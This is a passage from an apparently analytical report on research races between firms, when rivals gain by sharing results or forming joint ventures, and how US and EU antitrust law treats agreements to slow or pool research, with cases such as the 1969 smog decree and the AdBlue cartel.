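| Only the first laboratory has finished it | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Both have finished it | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

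The leader works harder than the follower because its next success wins the prize. In the example, that success would take the leader from a position worth 0.53 to a prize of 1, a gain of 0.47. The follower's next success would take it from a position worth 0.05 to one worth 0.30, a gain of only 0.25, because it would draw level but still have to win the second stage.

Both firms speed up if the follower catches up. The former leader has more to gain from winning at once because its position is now worth only 0.30, and the former follower now needs only one more success to win. Each also speeds up in response to the other. Grossman and Shapiro proved that this pattern holds for any research costs that rise more and more steeply with speed, and that firms always race harder when tied near the end than when tied at the start.

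The effect of a firm first taking the lead is less certain. The leader is nearer to the prize, which encourages it to speed up, but its rival may slow down or quit, which reduces the pressure on the leader. Grossman and Shapiro ran simulations over a wide range of prizes, costs and discount rates. If the follower stayed in the race, the leader usually sped up. The follower never sped up in the simulations, although Grossman and Shapiro constructed a special case in which it would. In that case, each firm would prefer to go slowly throughout if the other did too, but each speeds up after the first breakthrough because the other has.

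Subjects in the laboratory experiment described in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* behaved in much the same way. Researchers paired them at random and varied their starting positions and their distance from the finish. Average effort was highest when the players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers, so a sharing agreement that keeps rivals level also keeps them in the position where they work hardest.

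### Sharing only the first stage

Grossman and Shapiro considered three ways of changing a two-stage race. The leader could license its first result to the follower. The government could grant a patent on that result, which would force the other firm out. Or the firms could do the first stage together in a joint venture and then compete in the second.

A licence lets the follower skip the rest of the first stage. The pair saves the cost of rediscovering what the leader knows and gets a second laboratory working on the final stage. But the licence also brings the firms level, and they then compete intensely. Together they gain from a licence if the benefits outweigh the effect of this competition. In the example, the firms' combined value is 0.608 when they are level and 0.586 when one is ahead, so they gain from a licence.

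In the simulations where the follower stayed in the race, a licence was most often worthwhile when the firms were in a hurry and working faster was expensive enough to limit their rivalry. A large prize made licensing less attractive. Where the follower would have quit, a licence kept it in the race, but this was worthwhile only if a second laboratory sped up the work enough to justify its cost.

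The prospect of a high licensing fee can speed up the first stage. Grossman and Shapiro noted that firms might therefore want to commit in advance not to license, but that such a commitment would be hard to make.

An intermediate patent has almost the opposite effects. It ends the race early, so one laboratory completes the second stage without pressure from a rival. In the example, that laboratory's expected payoff is 0.642, more than the leader's and follower's combined payoff without the patent. But the patent also makes the first stage winner-takes-all, and the laboratories work at a rate of 0.46 in that stage instead of 0.35. For some costs and discount rates, the laboratories would welcome such a patent once one of them was ahead, even though their combined expected payoff at the start would have been higher without it.

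The joint venture removes rivalry from the first stage. The firms choose their first-stage effort together, and both receive the result as soon as either laboratory has it, so neither spends money catching up. A licence also gives both firms the first result, but only after they have raced for it, so the venture is better for them whenever they would sign a licence.

The disadvantage of a research joint venture is that both firms always start the final stage tied, so they cannot avoid the most expensive part of the race. Without a venture, they would avoid it if the leader finished before the follower caught up or if the follower dropped out. This was Grossman and Shapiro's main warning, and they found cases in which a venture reduced the firms' joint profits even though running it cost nothing extra. These cases arose when fixed costs were large or the prize was small, so that a follower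 would have quit without the venture.

The example shows this if we add a fixed cost of 0.08 a year for as long as a laboratory stays open. A follower would then have to spend at least 0.40, on average, to finish the first stage and reach a level race worth only 0.24 to it, so it quits.

| Arrangement | Combined profit, no fixed cost | Expected wait (years) | Combined profit, fixed cost of 0.08 | Expected wait (years) |
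|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race in both stages | 0.359 | 3.1 | 0.080 | 3.1 |
| Licence for the first result | 0.374 | 2.1 | not worth signing | – |
| Patent on the first result | 0.373 | 3.9 | 0.080 | 3.1 |
| Joint venture in the first stage | 0.407 | 3.2 | 0.074 | 1.9 |

(The figure for the licence assumes that the leader takes the whole gain from the deal.)

Without the fixed cost, the venture is clearly the laboratories' best choice, and it hardly slows the discovery. They work less hard in the first stage, but the guaranteed tie in the second makes up nearly all the lost time. With the fixed cost, the venture lowers their combined profit from 0.080 to 0.074 and brings the discovery forward by more than a year, because it keeps a rival in the race that would have given up. The public might welcome the venture if the discovery is useful, but it would not help anyone who wanted to slow the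 race, and the laboratories have no reason to form it.

Two details limit what one can conclude from this. The follower's exit doesn't always make a venture unprofitable, since the savings in the first stage may still outweigh the fiercer competition in the second. The ventures in the example also keep both laboratories open and only coordinate their spending, and Grossman and Shapiro doubted that antitrust authorities would approve an arrangement without a common laboratory.

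They concluded that cooperation is generally most attractive where competition would otherwise be intense, as when the prize is large. That fits their findings on joint ventures but fits those on licences less well, because a licence for a large prize starts the contest that the firms want to avoid.

### Why rivals stop sharing near the end

In a longer project, rivals could share some results and keep others to themselves. Erkal and Minehart (2007), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, asked how firms' willingness to share changes as they approach the market. In their model, each firm has a fixed success rate and research cost, and every step of the project is equally hard. The first firm to finish has a monopoly until the second finishes, and then they compete. A leader can sell its latest result to a follower, and the firms make the deal whenever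 it raises their joint profit.

If the follower would never give up, the firms are always more willing to share an early result than a late one. Sharing either result saves the follower the cost of one research step. But the leader loses more by sharing its last result, because it has already finished the project and gives up a monopoly it holds. Sharing an earlier result only lowers its chance of a monopoly later, since it may still finish first.

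Suppose research costs each firm 0.5 a year, a monopolist earns 2 a year, and two competitors earn 0.5 each. If the leader shared its final result, the pair would lose 1 a year in profit and save only 0.5 a year in research until the follower would have finished on its own, so the firms won't share. If the research has two steps, each with a success rate of 0.5 a year, and the interest rate is 20%, sharing the final result would reduce the pair's joint value from 5.7 to 5.0, but sharing the result of the first step would raise it from 3.4 to 3.9.

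The pattern can reverse if a follower would drop out. A follower is more likely to drop out early, when most of its work is still ahead, so a leader may refuse to share then in the hope that it will. A follower that has nearly finished will stay in the race whatever the leader does, so the leader might as well sell it the last result if competition between them wouldn't reduce profits too much. This can happen during an actual race only if the firms are patient and good at research, with a yearly success rate above about 1.6 times the interest rate.

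In this model, firms withhold results because sharing them threatens future profits. If the firms could also act as a single monopolist in the final market, they would share every result as soon as they had it. So a ban on collusion in the product market protects consumers but also leads rivals to guard their late-stage results.

In the published version, *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* (2014), Erkal and Minehart added that differences in research ability can also reverse the usual pattern. They gave the example of General Motors and Toyota, which worked together on fuel cells for cars for more than six years but ended the collaboration in 2006 because they could no longer agree on terms for sharing intellectual property. They also cited a study of biotechnology alliances by Lerner and Merges, who found that firms had formed most of them at the earliest stages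 of research. Both facts fit the model, but a quarrel could also explain the first, and a general preference for cheap early projects could explain the second.

Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, found that cooperation is even less likely once one firm is ahead. In his model, firms one step apart cooperate only if competing would lose them money and cooperating would save them a lot. Firms further apart never cooperate. When firms do cooperate, they proceed slowly. A sample of 86 experimental races broadly supported these conclusions, although the subjects' behaviour was less clear-cut than the theory predicted. The leader in Grossman and Shapiro's model was more willing to sell its result, so how far an established lead rules out cooperation depends on the model. But the laboratories are most likely to agree while none of them knows who will be ahead.

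### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement may also leave out some racers. Suppose two of three racing laboratories agree to maximise their combined profit, which means slowing down. The third might take advantage by working harder, or it might slow down too. Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's model lead to opposite predictions about the third laboratory's response.

Slower rivals affect the outsider just as fewer rivals would. The outsider invests more if costs are a lump sum, as in Loury's model, because its money is more likely to pay off, but less if they are running costs, because it faces less threat.

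| | Lump-sum costs: all three race | Lump-sum costs: two agree | Running costs: all three race | Running costs: two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of each member | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Success rate of the outsider | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Profit of each member | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.203 |
| Profit of the outsider | 0.204 | 0.259 | 0.191 | 0.230 |

In the lump-sum race, the outsider's extra effort cancels about a tenth of the slowdown, so the agreement still works, but less well. Loury's result does not hold for an outsider whose success rate exceeds its rivals' combined rate by more than the discount rate. Such an outsider would cut back when its rivals slow down, because it would need less effort to stay ahead of them.

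Whichever way the outsider responds, it gains more than the two laboratories that made the sacrifice, so each of the three would like the other two to reach an agreement without it. Each would do better still if all three joined, earning a profit of 0.266 under lump-sum costs and 0.258 under running costs. A laboratory that expected the other two to go ahead regardless would therefore choose to join them, though under lump-sum costs it would gain less than 3% by doing so.

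## 1969 to 2024: what antitrust law lets research rivals agree on

Racing laboratories benefit most from an agreement that all of them join, but such an agreement is also the most likely to break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the basic American rule, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban almost any contract, since a firm that promises its goods to one customer can't sell them to another. The Supreme Court therefore held in 1911 that Section 1 covers only unreasonable restraints, and judges have developed two main tests for what is unreasonable.

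### Two tests, and promises that serve a larger project

Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning courts condemn them without examining their justification or effects. Competitors who fix prices, for example, can't defend themselves by proving that the prices were fair. This rule may occasionally prohibit a harmless agreement, but price-fixing almost always does harm, and a full inquiry into every case would be slow and expensive.

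Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can reply that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Plaintiffs rarely reach this last step, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

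A promise not to compete may also be an ancillary restraint, meaning that it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration, and courts then judge the two together. William Howard Taft, the future president, gave the classic account as an appeals judge in 1898. Someone buying a bakery may insist that the seller not open another one across the street, since the purchase would otherwise be worth little. If two bakers make the same promise without any sale, they are dividing up the town. Similarly, two laboratories that exchange secrets for a joint project may need to promise not to use them elsewhere, but if they only promise to work more slowly, there is no joint project that requires the promise.

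The NCAA, which organises American college sport, allowed each college football team to appear on television at most six times in two years. The Supreme Court reviewed this limit in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). Agreements among competitors to limit output are normally per se illegal because scarcity raises prices just as price-fixing does. But colleges can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, so the Court applied the rule of reason. The NCAA still lost, because its plan raised prices and reduced the number of televised games without a sufficient benefit to competition.

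Research effort isn't output in quite the same sense. Two laboratories that stop repeating each other's work may make as many discoveries as before at a lower cost, and they could claim that saving as a benefit under the rule of reason. An agreement whose only effect was to delay discoveries would be harder to defend.

The rivals might argue that a slower pace is safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap, dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Defendants could not argue that competition itself was harmful, and anyone who wanted an exception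 had to ask Congress for it. The Court did leave room for professional rules that help competition work, so a common safety standard may be lawful, but this exception does not cover a general agreement to compete less because competition is unsafe.

### The car makers and the smog

Scientists established in the early 1950s that cars were a major cause of smog. In July 1955, the American car manufacturers signed a cross-licensing agreement on pollution-control equipment. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1973), the companies exchanged all their technical data on the licensed devices under the agreement. They also agreed, through a joint engineering committee, that none would publish its results or offer a new device to the public without the others' consent.

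The Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in January 1969. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outsiders. A grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. After eight months of negotiation, the parties settled by consent decree, a court order that defendants accept without admitting wrongdoing.

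Much of the case concerned a simple device, developed by General Motors, that fed unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine. TIME reported that it cost the buyer $5 to $10 and that all manufacturers had used it royalty-free since their 1963 models. The government alleged that the manufacturers could have installed it a year earlier but had agreed to wait. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want.

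Fifteen states then brought their own complaint, the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the companies had agreed to do all pollution research "on a non-competitive basis" and to install new equipment only on a common date. The states claimed that in 1961 the companies agreed to keep the crankcase device off cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although some manufacturers had been willing to install it sooner. They also claimed that in 1962 the companies agreed to delay an improved version that California was planning to make compulsory. The states asked for an order forcing the companies to speed up their research until they had made up for the lost time.

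### What the models would have predicted

Judging by models of sharing, the cross-licence would have slowed research even if nobody had agreed on installation dates. A free licence removes both the royalties that the first company to succeed could have charged the others and each company's fear of having to pay them. These are the conditions of Doraszelski's waiting game, and Silipo and Weiss found that firms usually spend less on research when they must share their discoveries with each other.

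In the two-laboratory example, suppose that both laboratories can use any invention free of charge and that, because neither gains an advantage over the other, the invention is worth only 0.2 to each instead of 1 to the winner. Each laboratory's success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.09 a year, and the expected wait grows from about nine months to almost six years. If the invention is worth 0.05 to each, the expected wait is fifteen years.

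Car makers may have had even less to gain. Cleaner air benefits everyone in a city, not just the person who buys the cleaner car, so a device that every manufacturer installed would attract few customers to any of them. Manufacturers could even have reason not to want a successful invention, because a 1960 California law made exhaust controls compulsory once the state had approved two workable devices. Because so much of the benefit went to others, even an unrestrained race was probably too slow. The industry needed a larger reward for success or a legal requirement, but the agreement reduced the reward.

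Companies that sold devices instead of cars had a stronger incentive to develop exhaust controls. The car manufacturers had claimed that it was technologically impossible to install new controls on all their 1966 models. According to the Justice Department, they managed it only because outside companies had developed similar equipment. But these companies depended on the manufacturers as customers. The states alleged that the manufacturers evaluated outsiders' patents jointly and required that any favourable terms one of them obtained be available to all. An inventor who could not make manufacturers compete for an invention would expect a smaller prize, so the agreement may have discouraged research by companies outside it.

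The case is an imperfect test of the theory, though. The alleged delays concerned equipment that already existed, so they are more direct evidence of harm from agreeing when to install a device than of harm from sharing patents. If competitors could easily have copied the crankcase device anyway, free licensing would have reduced its inventor's reward by less. The companies also kept some independence, since Chrysler insisted on modifying the engine when the others preferred to add devices.

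Judge Manuel Real, who heard the private and state claims in 1973, called the results of the cooperation "less than spectacular". He thought they gave some support to the theory that industry makes an enthusiastic effort only when it can profit. But he wrote that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself.

Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing available devices, but he still refused to make them fit pollution controls to cars they had already sold. He held that antitrust remedies existed to restore competition, and the plaintiffs admitted that the companies were now "competing like crazy". He considered smog a public nuisance that needed a different legal remedy. An appeals court agreed. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1976), it reasoned that the relevant statute allowed orders against threatened losses but not repayment of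 past ones. The courts gave the smog plaintiffs no antitrust remedy for damage to public health, just as they did not accept public safety as a defence of the engineers' agreement.

### Sharing old inventions and future ones

A summary published with *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (C.D. Cal. 1981) describes the 1969 consent decree as a ban on sharing confidential information about emission controls and on presenting a united front to regulators. The Justice Department agreed to relax the decree in 1981, but the court set that agreement aside because the department had not followed the required public procedure.

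The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California put the relaxed version into effect. It prohibits the car makers from agreeing to delay pollution controls or to restrict each other's decisions about installation dates, but it allows otherwise lawful joint research. A manufacturer that signs a cross-licence covering patents it has yet to acquire must send a copy to the Justice Department, but licences for specific existing patents are exempt. The manufacturers must also license the patents they had shared before the 1969 decree to anyone who asks, generally without royalties.

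This division makes economic sense. Free access to an existing invention spreads its benefits and can't discourage the research behind it, which is already complete. A promise to share future inventions may still be worthwhile, but it deserves a closer look because it affects how hard the companies will try to make them.

### What Congress protected in 1984 and 1993

Katz and Ordover describe a common view in the early 1980s that outdated antitrust rules were keeping American firms from competing in high technology while Japan successfully promoted its own. Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* extended the act to joint production and changed its name to match.

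The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a joint venture broadly. Two or more parties qualify if they work together on experiments, engineering techniques, prototypes or production, or if they just collect and exchange research information. They don't need to set up a separate company or a shared laboratory.

Courts can't treat such a venture as per se illegal. They must judge whether it is reasonable, considering its effects on competition in research as well as in products. This protection is automatic. The Act requires notice to the government only for its limit on damages, although Katz and Ordover described the protection itself as depending on advance notice.

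A successful plaintiff in an ordinary US antitrust suit collects three times the damages suffered, plus legal costs. If the partners in a research joint venture have notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the plaintiff recovers only the actual damages, plus interest and costs. The partners have 90 days after signing to give notice of who they are and what the venture is for, and 90 days after any change in membership to report it. The government publishes a general description of the venture but keeps the rest of the notification confidential.

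With damages limited, the government can still sue, and a private plaintiff can still ask a court to stop the venture. For joint production, the U.S. Code's *Cooperative Research* limits damages only if the main production facilities are in the United States and any foreign company controlling a partner comes from a country whose antitrust law treats American companies as well as domestic ones.

### The promise to do less research elsewhere

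The Act also lists activities that do not count as part of a protected joint venture. Partners may not divide markets or, with narrow exceptions, coordinate marketing. They may exchange information about prices or costs only if the venture reasonably requires it. Some bills before Congress in 1989 would also have protected joint marketing, but the 1993 law extended protection only as far as joint production.

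For a research race, the most important exclusion is section 2(b)(3)(B), which covers any agreement "to restrict or require participation" by a partner in other research and development. The only exception is for restrictions reasonably required to prevent misappropriation of secrets the partners contributed or of the venture's results. Two laboratories that share a secret process may therefore promise not to take it into a competing project, but they can't rely on the Act to protect a promise to stay out of competing research on the grounds that such research would be wasteful or dangerous.

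This exception is narrower than the general doctrine of ancillary restraints. Another provision in the same list allows some restrictions on the partners if reasonably required to carry out the venture, but it expressly leaves restrictions on other research to the narrower exception. A venture that could not attract investment unless its members stopped competing with it might therefore have a good argument under ordinary antitrust law and still fall outside the Act.

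A promise excluded from the Act loses the guarantee of rule-of-reason review and the limit on damages, but it isn't automatically illegal. The parties can still defend it under the Sherman Act, and they may succeed if it is ancillary to a real research project. They risk both per se condemnation and triple damages if the promise is a standalone cap on research.

The partners may still be able to slow down within the venture by choosing a modest budget for their joint project, although a court could decide that such a budget harms competition in research. But to keep the Act's full protection, the venture must leave each partner free to run its own programme as fast as it likes. Even if both slowed to the joint optimum, each would be tempted to speed up again to try to win the whole prize.

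Requiring firms to share the results of their private research would weaken the temptation, but section 2(b)(3)(A) excludes that too. The exclusion covers agreements that restrict or require the sharing of inventions made outside the venture, again with an exception for protecting secrets. The data exchange under the 1955 smog agreement would probably have qualified as a joint venture, but the Act would not have covered a requirement to license independent inventions or the agreement to hold finished devices back from the market.

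The simplest prize-sharing agreement is even further from what Congress had in mind. Under it, the laboratories share money but don't carry out, coordinate or exchange research, so the Act's definition offers them little support. To fit it better, they would have to turn their agreement into a research joint venture.

### Three rivals outside the venture

In April 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including a "safety zone" for research. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration for reducing competition in research if at least three other independent organisations had the resources and incentive to do closely comparable work. The safety zone did not protect per se illegal agreements.

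This limit allowed collaborations that would do little to slow a race. Suppose two competitors in a larger field choose their research effort to maximise their combined profit while everyone else continues to race. The results below use the running costs and 10% discount rate from the earlier example.

| Laboratories in the race | Independent rivals left | Fall in the combined success rate when two cooperate | Enough rivals for the safety zone? |
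|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 61% | No |
| 3 | 1 | 19% | No |
| 4 | 2 | 9% | No |
| 5 | 3 | 5% | Yes |

With three rivals outside the collaboration, customers lose little if the partners slow their research. For the same reason, the collaboration would barely slow the race for the benefit of people who aren't in it. It could still save the partners money by keeping them from repeating each other's experiments.

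The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, with the FTC voting three to two in favour. They considered the guidelines outdated and told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. Withdrawal removed the safety zone and left laboratories less certain how officials would treat them, but it did not change the Sherman Act or the protections Congress had enacted. In 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance.

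### The European rules

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU counterpart of Section 1 of the Sherman Act (Hua and Belfield 2021, *AI & Antitrust*). It prohibits agreements that restrict competition and affect trade between member states, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement to slow research therefore falls within its terms.

Companies based elsewhere must also comply with EU competition law if their agreements affect competition in the EU. Hua and Belfield note that fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover and that private claims can be larger. In one British case against Mastercard, the claimants sought £14 billion for 46 million consumers, although the original European decision had imposed no fine.

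Article 101(3) allows an agreement that restricts competition if it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, and it must give consumers a fair share of the benefit. It may contain only restrictions indispensable to that benefit, and it must leave a substantial part of the market open to competition.

A block exemption spares the partners in many research agreements from proving all this individually. The current regulation took effect in July 2023 and runs until June 2035. Competing companies qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign. The exemption lasts as long as the joint research and, if the partners also exploit the results together, for seven years after the first sale in the EU. All partners must have full access to the final results, a requirement similar to one Erkal and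 Minehart noted in an earlier version adopted in 2000.

Certain terms disqualify the whole agreement. The partners may not fix prices or limit output, with some exceptions for joint production and sales. They also may not bar each other from independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same or a related field after the joint work ends. But the regulation allows them to agree not to do separate research in the same field while the joint project is under way.

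That differs from the American Act. In Europe, two small competitors can replace their race with a single project and promise not to run private programmes alongside it. The promise must be part of real joint research and end when that research does. The market-share limit excludes the largest competitors unless their agreement meets the conditions of Article 101(3) on its own.

In a 2022 draft of the regulation, the European Commission proposed counting independent research efforts, much as the American agencies did. The final version dropped that test. The Commission can instead withdraw the exemption from an individual agreement that does too much harm to competition in innovation.

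### Clean enough, by agreement

In July 2021, the Commission applied Article 101 to a slowdown in a case that closely resembled the one about smog. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel car exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies reached an understanding on the size of the AdBlue tanks, the distance a car should travel between refills and its average AdBlue consumption.

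The cars' emissions depended partly on how much AdBlue they used, and cleaning the exhaust better required larger tanks or more frequent refills. The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had avoided competing on it. Each could be confident that the others would not offer a noticeably cleaner car.

Volkswagen and BMW paid fines totalling €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, without price-fixing or division of markets, so it reduced the fines by 20%. Some of the companies' technical cooperation raised no competition concerns, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refilled the tank.

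### More research together, or less of it apart

American and European authorities have thus been more willing to let competitors combine their research than to let them restrain it. The American Act and the European block exemption protect projects meant to produce knowledge, but limits on a partner's other work are suspect under both. The smog decree and the AdBlue decision similarly allow joint technical work but prohibit agreements to withhold its benefits.

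That approach suits the research in these cases. Pollution controls were worth far more to the public than to the companies that made them, so competition was more likely to produce too little research than too much. Where research would harm outsiders, competition is more likely to produce too much of it, but the same restrictions would still apply.

European law offers a possible way around this. In 1999, the Commission approved an agreement among makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe to stop producing the least energy-efficient models. Customers lost some cheap machines, but the Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying efficient ones. However, the agreement covered the production of a harmful product and left the research behind it unrestricted. In the United States, *Professional Engineers* makes a similar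 argument much harder to win in court. Competitors who want to slow research because it is dangerous would have a stronger legal position with permission from Congress.

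## 1986 to the 2020s: joint ventures when knowledge leaks, and what real ventures did

Supporters of the 1984 Act wanted American firms to become more inventive, but race models don't predict that cooperation will have this effect. In those models, rivals gain by cooperating because they can do less research. A second body of theory, most of it published from 1986 on, recommends research joint ventures because they can increase research where spillovers would otherwise discourage it.

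Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, studied firms that agree, before starting a project, to share its costs and results. He found that an industry-wide agreement tends to benefit society if its members don't compete hard for customers, if knowledge would leak between them anyway, and if they can share much of what they learn. Such agreements also do more good in basic research than in development. But he found that a royalty-free cross-licence, like the one the car makers signed in 1955, reduces innovation however many firms join. Each dollar of research achieves more because more firms use the results, but the firms spend too little on research.

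Katz and Ordover later combined races and leaks in a single condition. Let W be what a firm gains by winning a race, compared with nobody winning, and L what it gains if its rival wins. A firm that spends more raises its own chance of winning and also changes its rival's chance. Let g be the change in the rival's chance for each point the firm adds to its own. If there are two firms, deciding on research jointly leads to more of it when

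g + L/W > 0

and to less when the sum is negative. The left-hand side measures whether one firm's research helps or hurts the other. In a winner-takes-all race, g is negative because each firm takes some of its chance from the other, and L is zero or worse, so cooperation reduces research. Suppose instead that the loser can copy the invention and gains 60% as much as the winner. Cooperation then increases research unless each point of extra chance for one firm costs the other more than 0.6 points. If firms can also learn from each other's unfinished work, g itself may be positive.

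### Two firms that learn from each other

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents the best-known model of spillovers. Two firms sell the same product and do research to make it more cheaply. They are not in a race, since both can succeed, and luck plays no part. A firm that pays to reduce its unit cost by x gets the whole reduction, and its rival gets a fraction β of it for free. The research costs kx²/2, so doubling the reduction costs four times as much. The firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce.

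Let D be the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the unit cost before research, and let b be the fall in price for each extra unit sold. If the firms choose their research separately, each pays for a reduction of

apart: x = D(2 − β) / [4.5bk − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose it together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each pays for

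together: x = D(1 + β) / [4.5bk − (1 + β)²]

The two formulas give the same answer when β is 0.5. Above that, cooperation increases research, and below it, cooperation reduces research.

The threshold is one half because a firm's sales depend twice as much on its own unit cost as on its rival's. When one firm cuts its unit cost by $1, its rival loses business to it, but the rival's own unit cost also falls by β dollars, and each of those dollars has twice the effect on the rival's sales. The rival therefore gains overall if 2β is more than 1. A firm acting alone ignores this effect on its rival, whereas partners take it into account.

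For example, suppose no customer would pay more than $100, the price falls by $1 for each extra unit sold, the unit cost starts at $40, and k is 4.

| | Spillover of 20%, apart | Spillover of 20%, together | Spillover of 80%, apart | Spillover of 80%, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reduction each firm pays for | $6.82 | $4.35 | $4.55 | $7.32 |
| Research spending per firm | $93 | $38 | $41 | $107 |
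| Fall in unit cost, including spillover | $8.18 | $5.22 | $8.18 | $13.17 |
| Price | $54.55 | $56.52 | $54.55 | $51.22 |
| Profit per firm | $424 | $435 | $475 | $488 |

Cooperation raises the firms' profits by similar amounts in both cases, but it costs customers about $2 a unit in one and saves them more than $3 in the other. The firms' enthusiasm for a venture is therefore a poor guide to whether customers will benefit. *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels* (Amir, Garcia and colleagues, 2011) found that firms gain the most from joint research budgets when spillovers are either very low or very high, and gain nothing when β is exactly 0.5.

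Unlike Loury's racers, these firms never do more research than would be best for firms and customers together, even when they act separately. When spillovers are low, competition comes closest to the research and output that would be best for both groups. The 1988 article ranked a complete cartel first for research in this case, but d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected the ranking after finding a reversed inequality.

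They also considered what determines the spillover. General research done long before a product exists probably leaks more than work on developing a particular device, and rivals can apply each other's research more easily to standardised products than to distinctive ones. The partners can also raise the spillover between themselves, up to 100% if they merge their laboratories.

The model is less reliable when spillovers are high, which is where it favours cooperation. Amir and colleagues cite earlier work by Rabah Amir arguing that it exaggerates the effect of leaks. In the model, when a firm cuts its costs through its own research, the second dollar of reduction costs three times as much as the first, but a dollar of reduction that leaks from a rival arrives in full. In Amir's analysis, the two-firm model breaks a plausible rule about spillovers once β exceeds about 0.41, which is below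 the threshold of one half. The exact number doesn't affect the general point that partners do more research if each firm's research helps the other.

### An agreement to do no research

When little knowledge leaks, firms may do research mainly to keep up with each other. In the example with no spillover, each firm pays for a reduction of $7.50 and earns $394. If neither did research, each would earn $400. But a firm that stopped while its rival continued would earn only $306, so neither gains by stopping alone.

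Amir and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma. Under the demand conditions they assume, it always arises when there is no spillover and never when the spillover is above 20%. The firms could escape it by agreeing to do no research. In the example, that agreement would leave the two firms $12.50 better off in total but cost their customers $212.50. Amir and colleagues proved that society always loses from such an agreement in this model.

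Cutting their research roughly in half would raise each firm's profit further, to $424. But either firm could exceed a limit, and its partner might not be able to tell. A complete ban may be easier to monitor, so firms might choose it even though it is less profitable.

In this dilemma, as in the patent race, each firm does research the pair would rather avoid. But in Loury's model society gains nothing from the extra research beyond what the firms gain, while here it lowers prices. Amir and colleagues think spillovers between competitors are low or moderate in most industries. If so, setting budgets jointly would more often reduce research than increase it, unless the partners also shared more of their results.

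### Pooling results without pooling decisions

Members of a research joint venture can share results, set their research budgets together, or do both. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) found that a venture whose members share results but set their own budgets makes less technical progress than independent firms and leads to higher prices. It also found that a venture that does both brings the greatest combined benefit to firms and customers when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and in most cases when they compete on price.

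The reason is free-riding. If the two firms in the example, with a natural spillover of 20%, agree to share everything, each firm's research lowers its rival's cost as much as its own, so doing more gives it no advantage over the rival. Each firm then pays for a cost reduction of only $3.75. With the rival's contribution, unit costs fall by $7.50 instead of $8.18, and the price rises from $54.55 to $55. Yet the firms earn more, $478 each instead of $424, because each spends $28 on research instead of $93.

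If the firms also set their research budgets together, each pays for a reduction of $8.57. Unit costs fall by $17.14, the price drops to $48.57 and each firm earns $514. Firms that promise to share results therefore also need to commit to paying for them, as Silipo and Weiss found in their model of uncertain research. But joint budgets without extra sharing would raise the price to $56.52.

Several ventures are sometimes better than a single one for the whole industry. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, found circumstances in which prices would be lower if the firms split into several ventures, each sharing results and setting a joint budget. In those circumstances, the best number was two. Competition between ventures can thus preserve some pressure to do research, while each venture still avoids leaks among its own members.

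### More approaches, or fewer

These models treat research as an amount of money or a reduction in costs, and leave out the choice of which projects to try. In *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2023), two firms choose from a range of projects, only one of which will work. The projects are equally promising, but some cost more than others, and a firm that spends more than its research budget has to borrow at interest. In a venture, the firms combine their budgets, pay for each project only once and both receive any innovation, which they then compete to sell.

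Suppose there are ten approaches, costing $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million, and each has a 10% chance of being the right one. Each firm has a budget of $23 million and can borrow more at 50% interest, a rate exaggerated to make the effect easy to see. If neither firm has the innovation, each earns $100 million. If only one has it, that firm earns $225 million and the other earns $50 million. If both have it, each earns $150 million.

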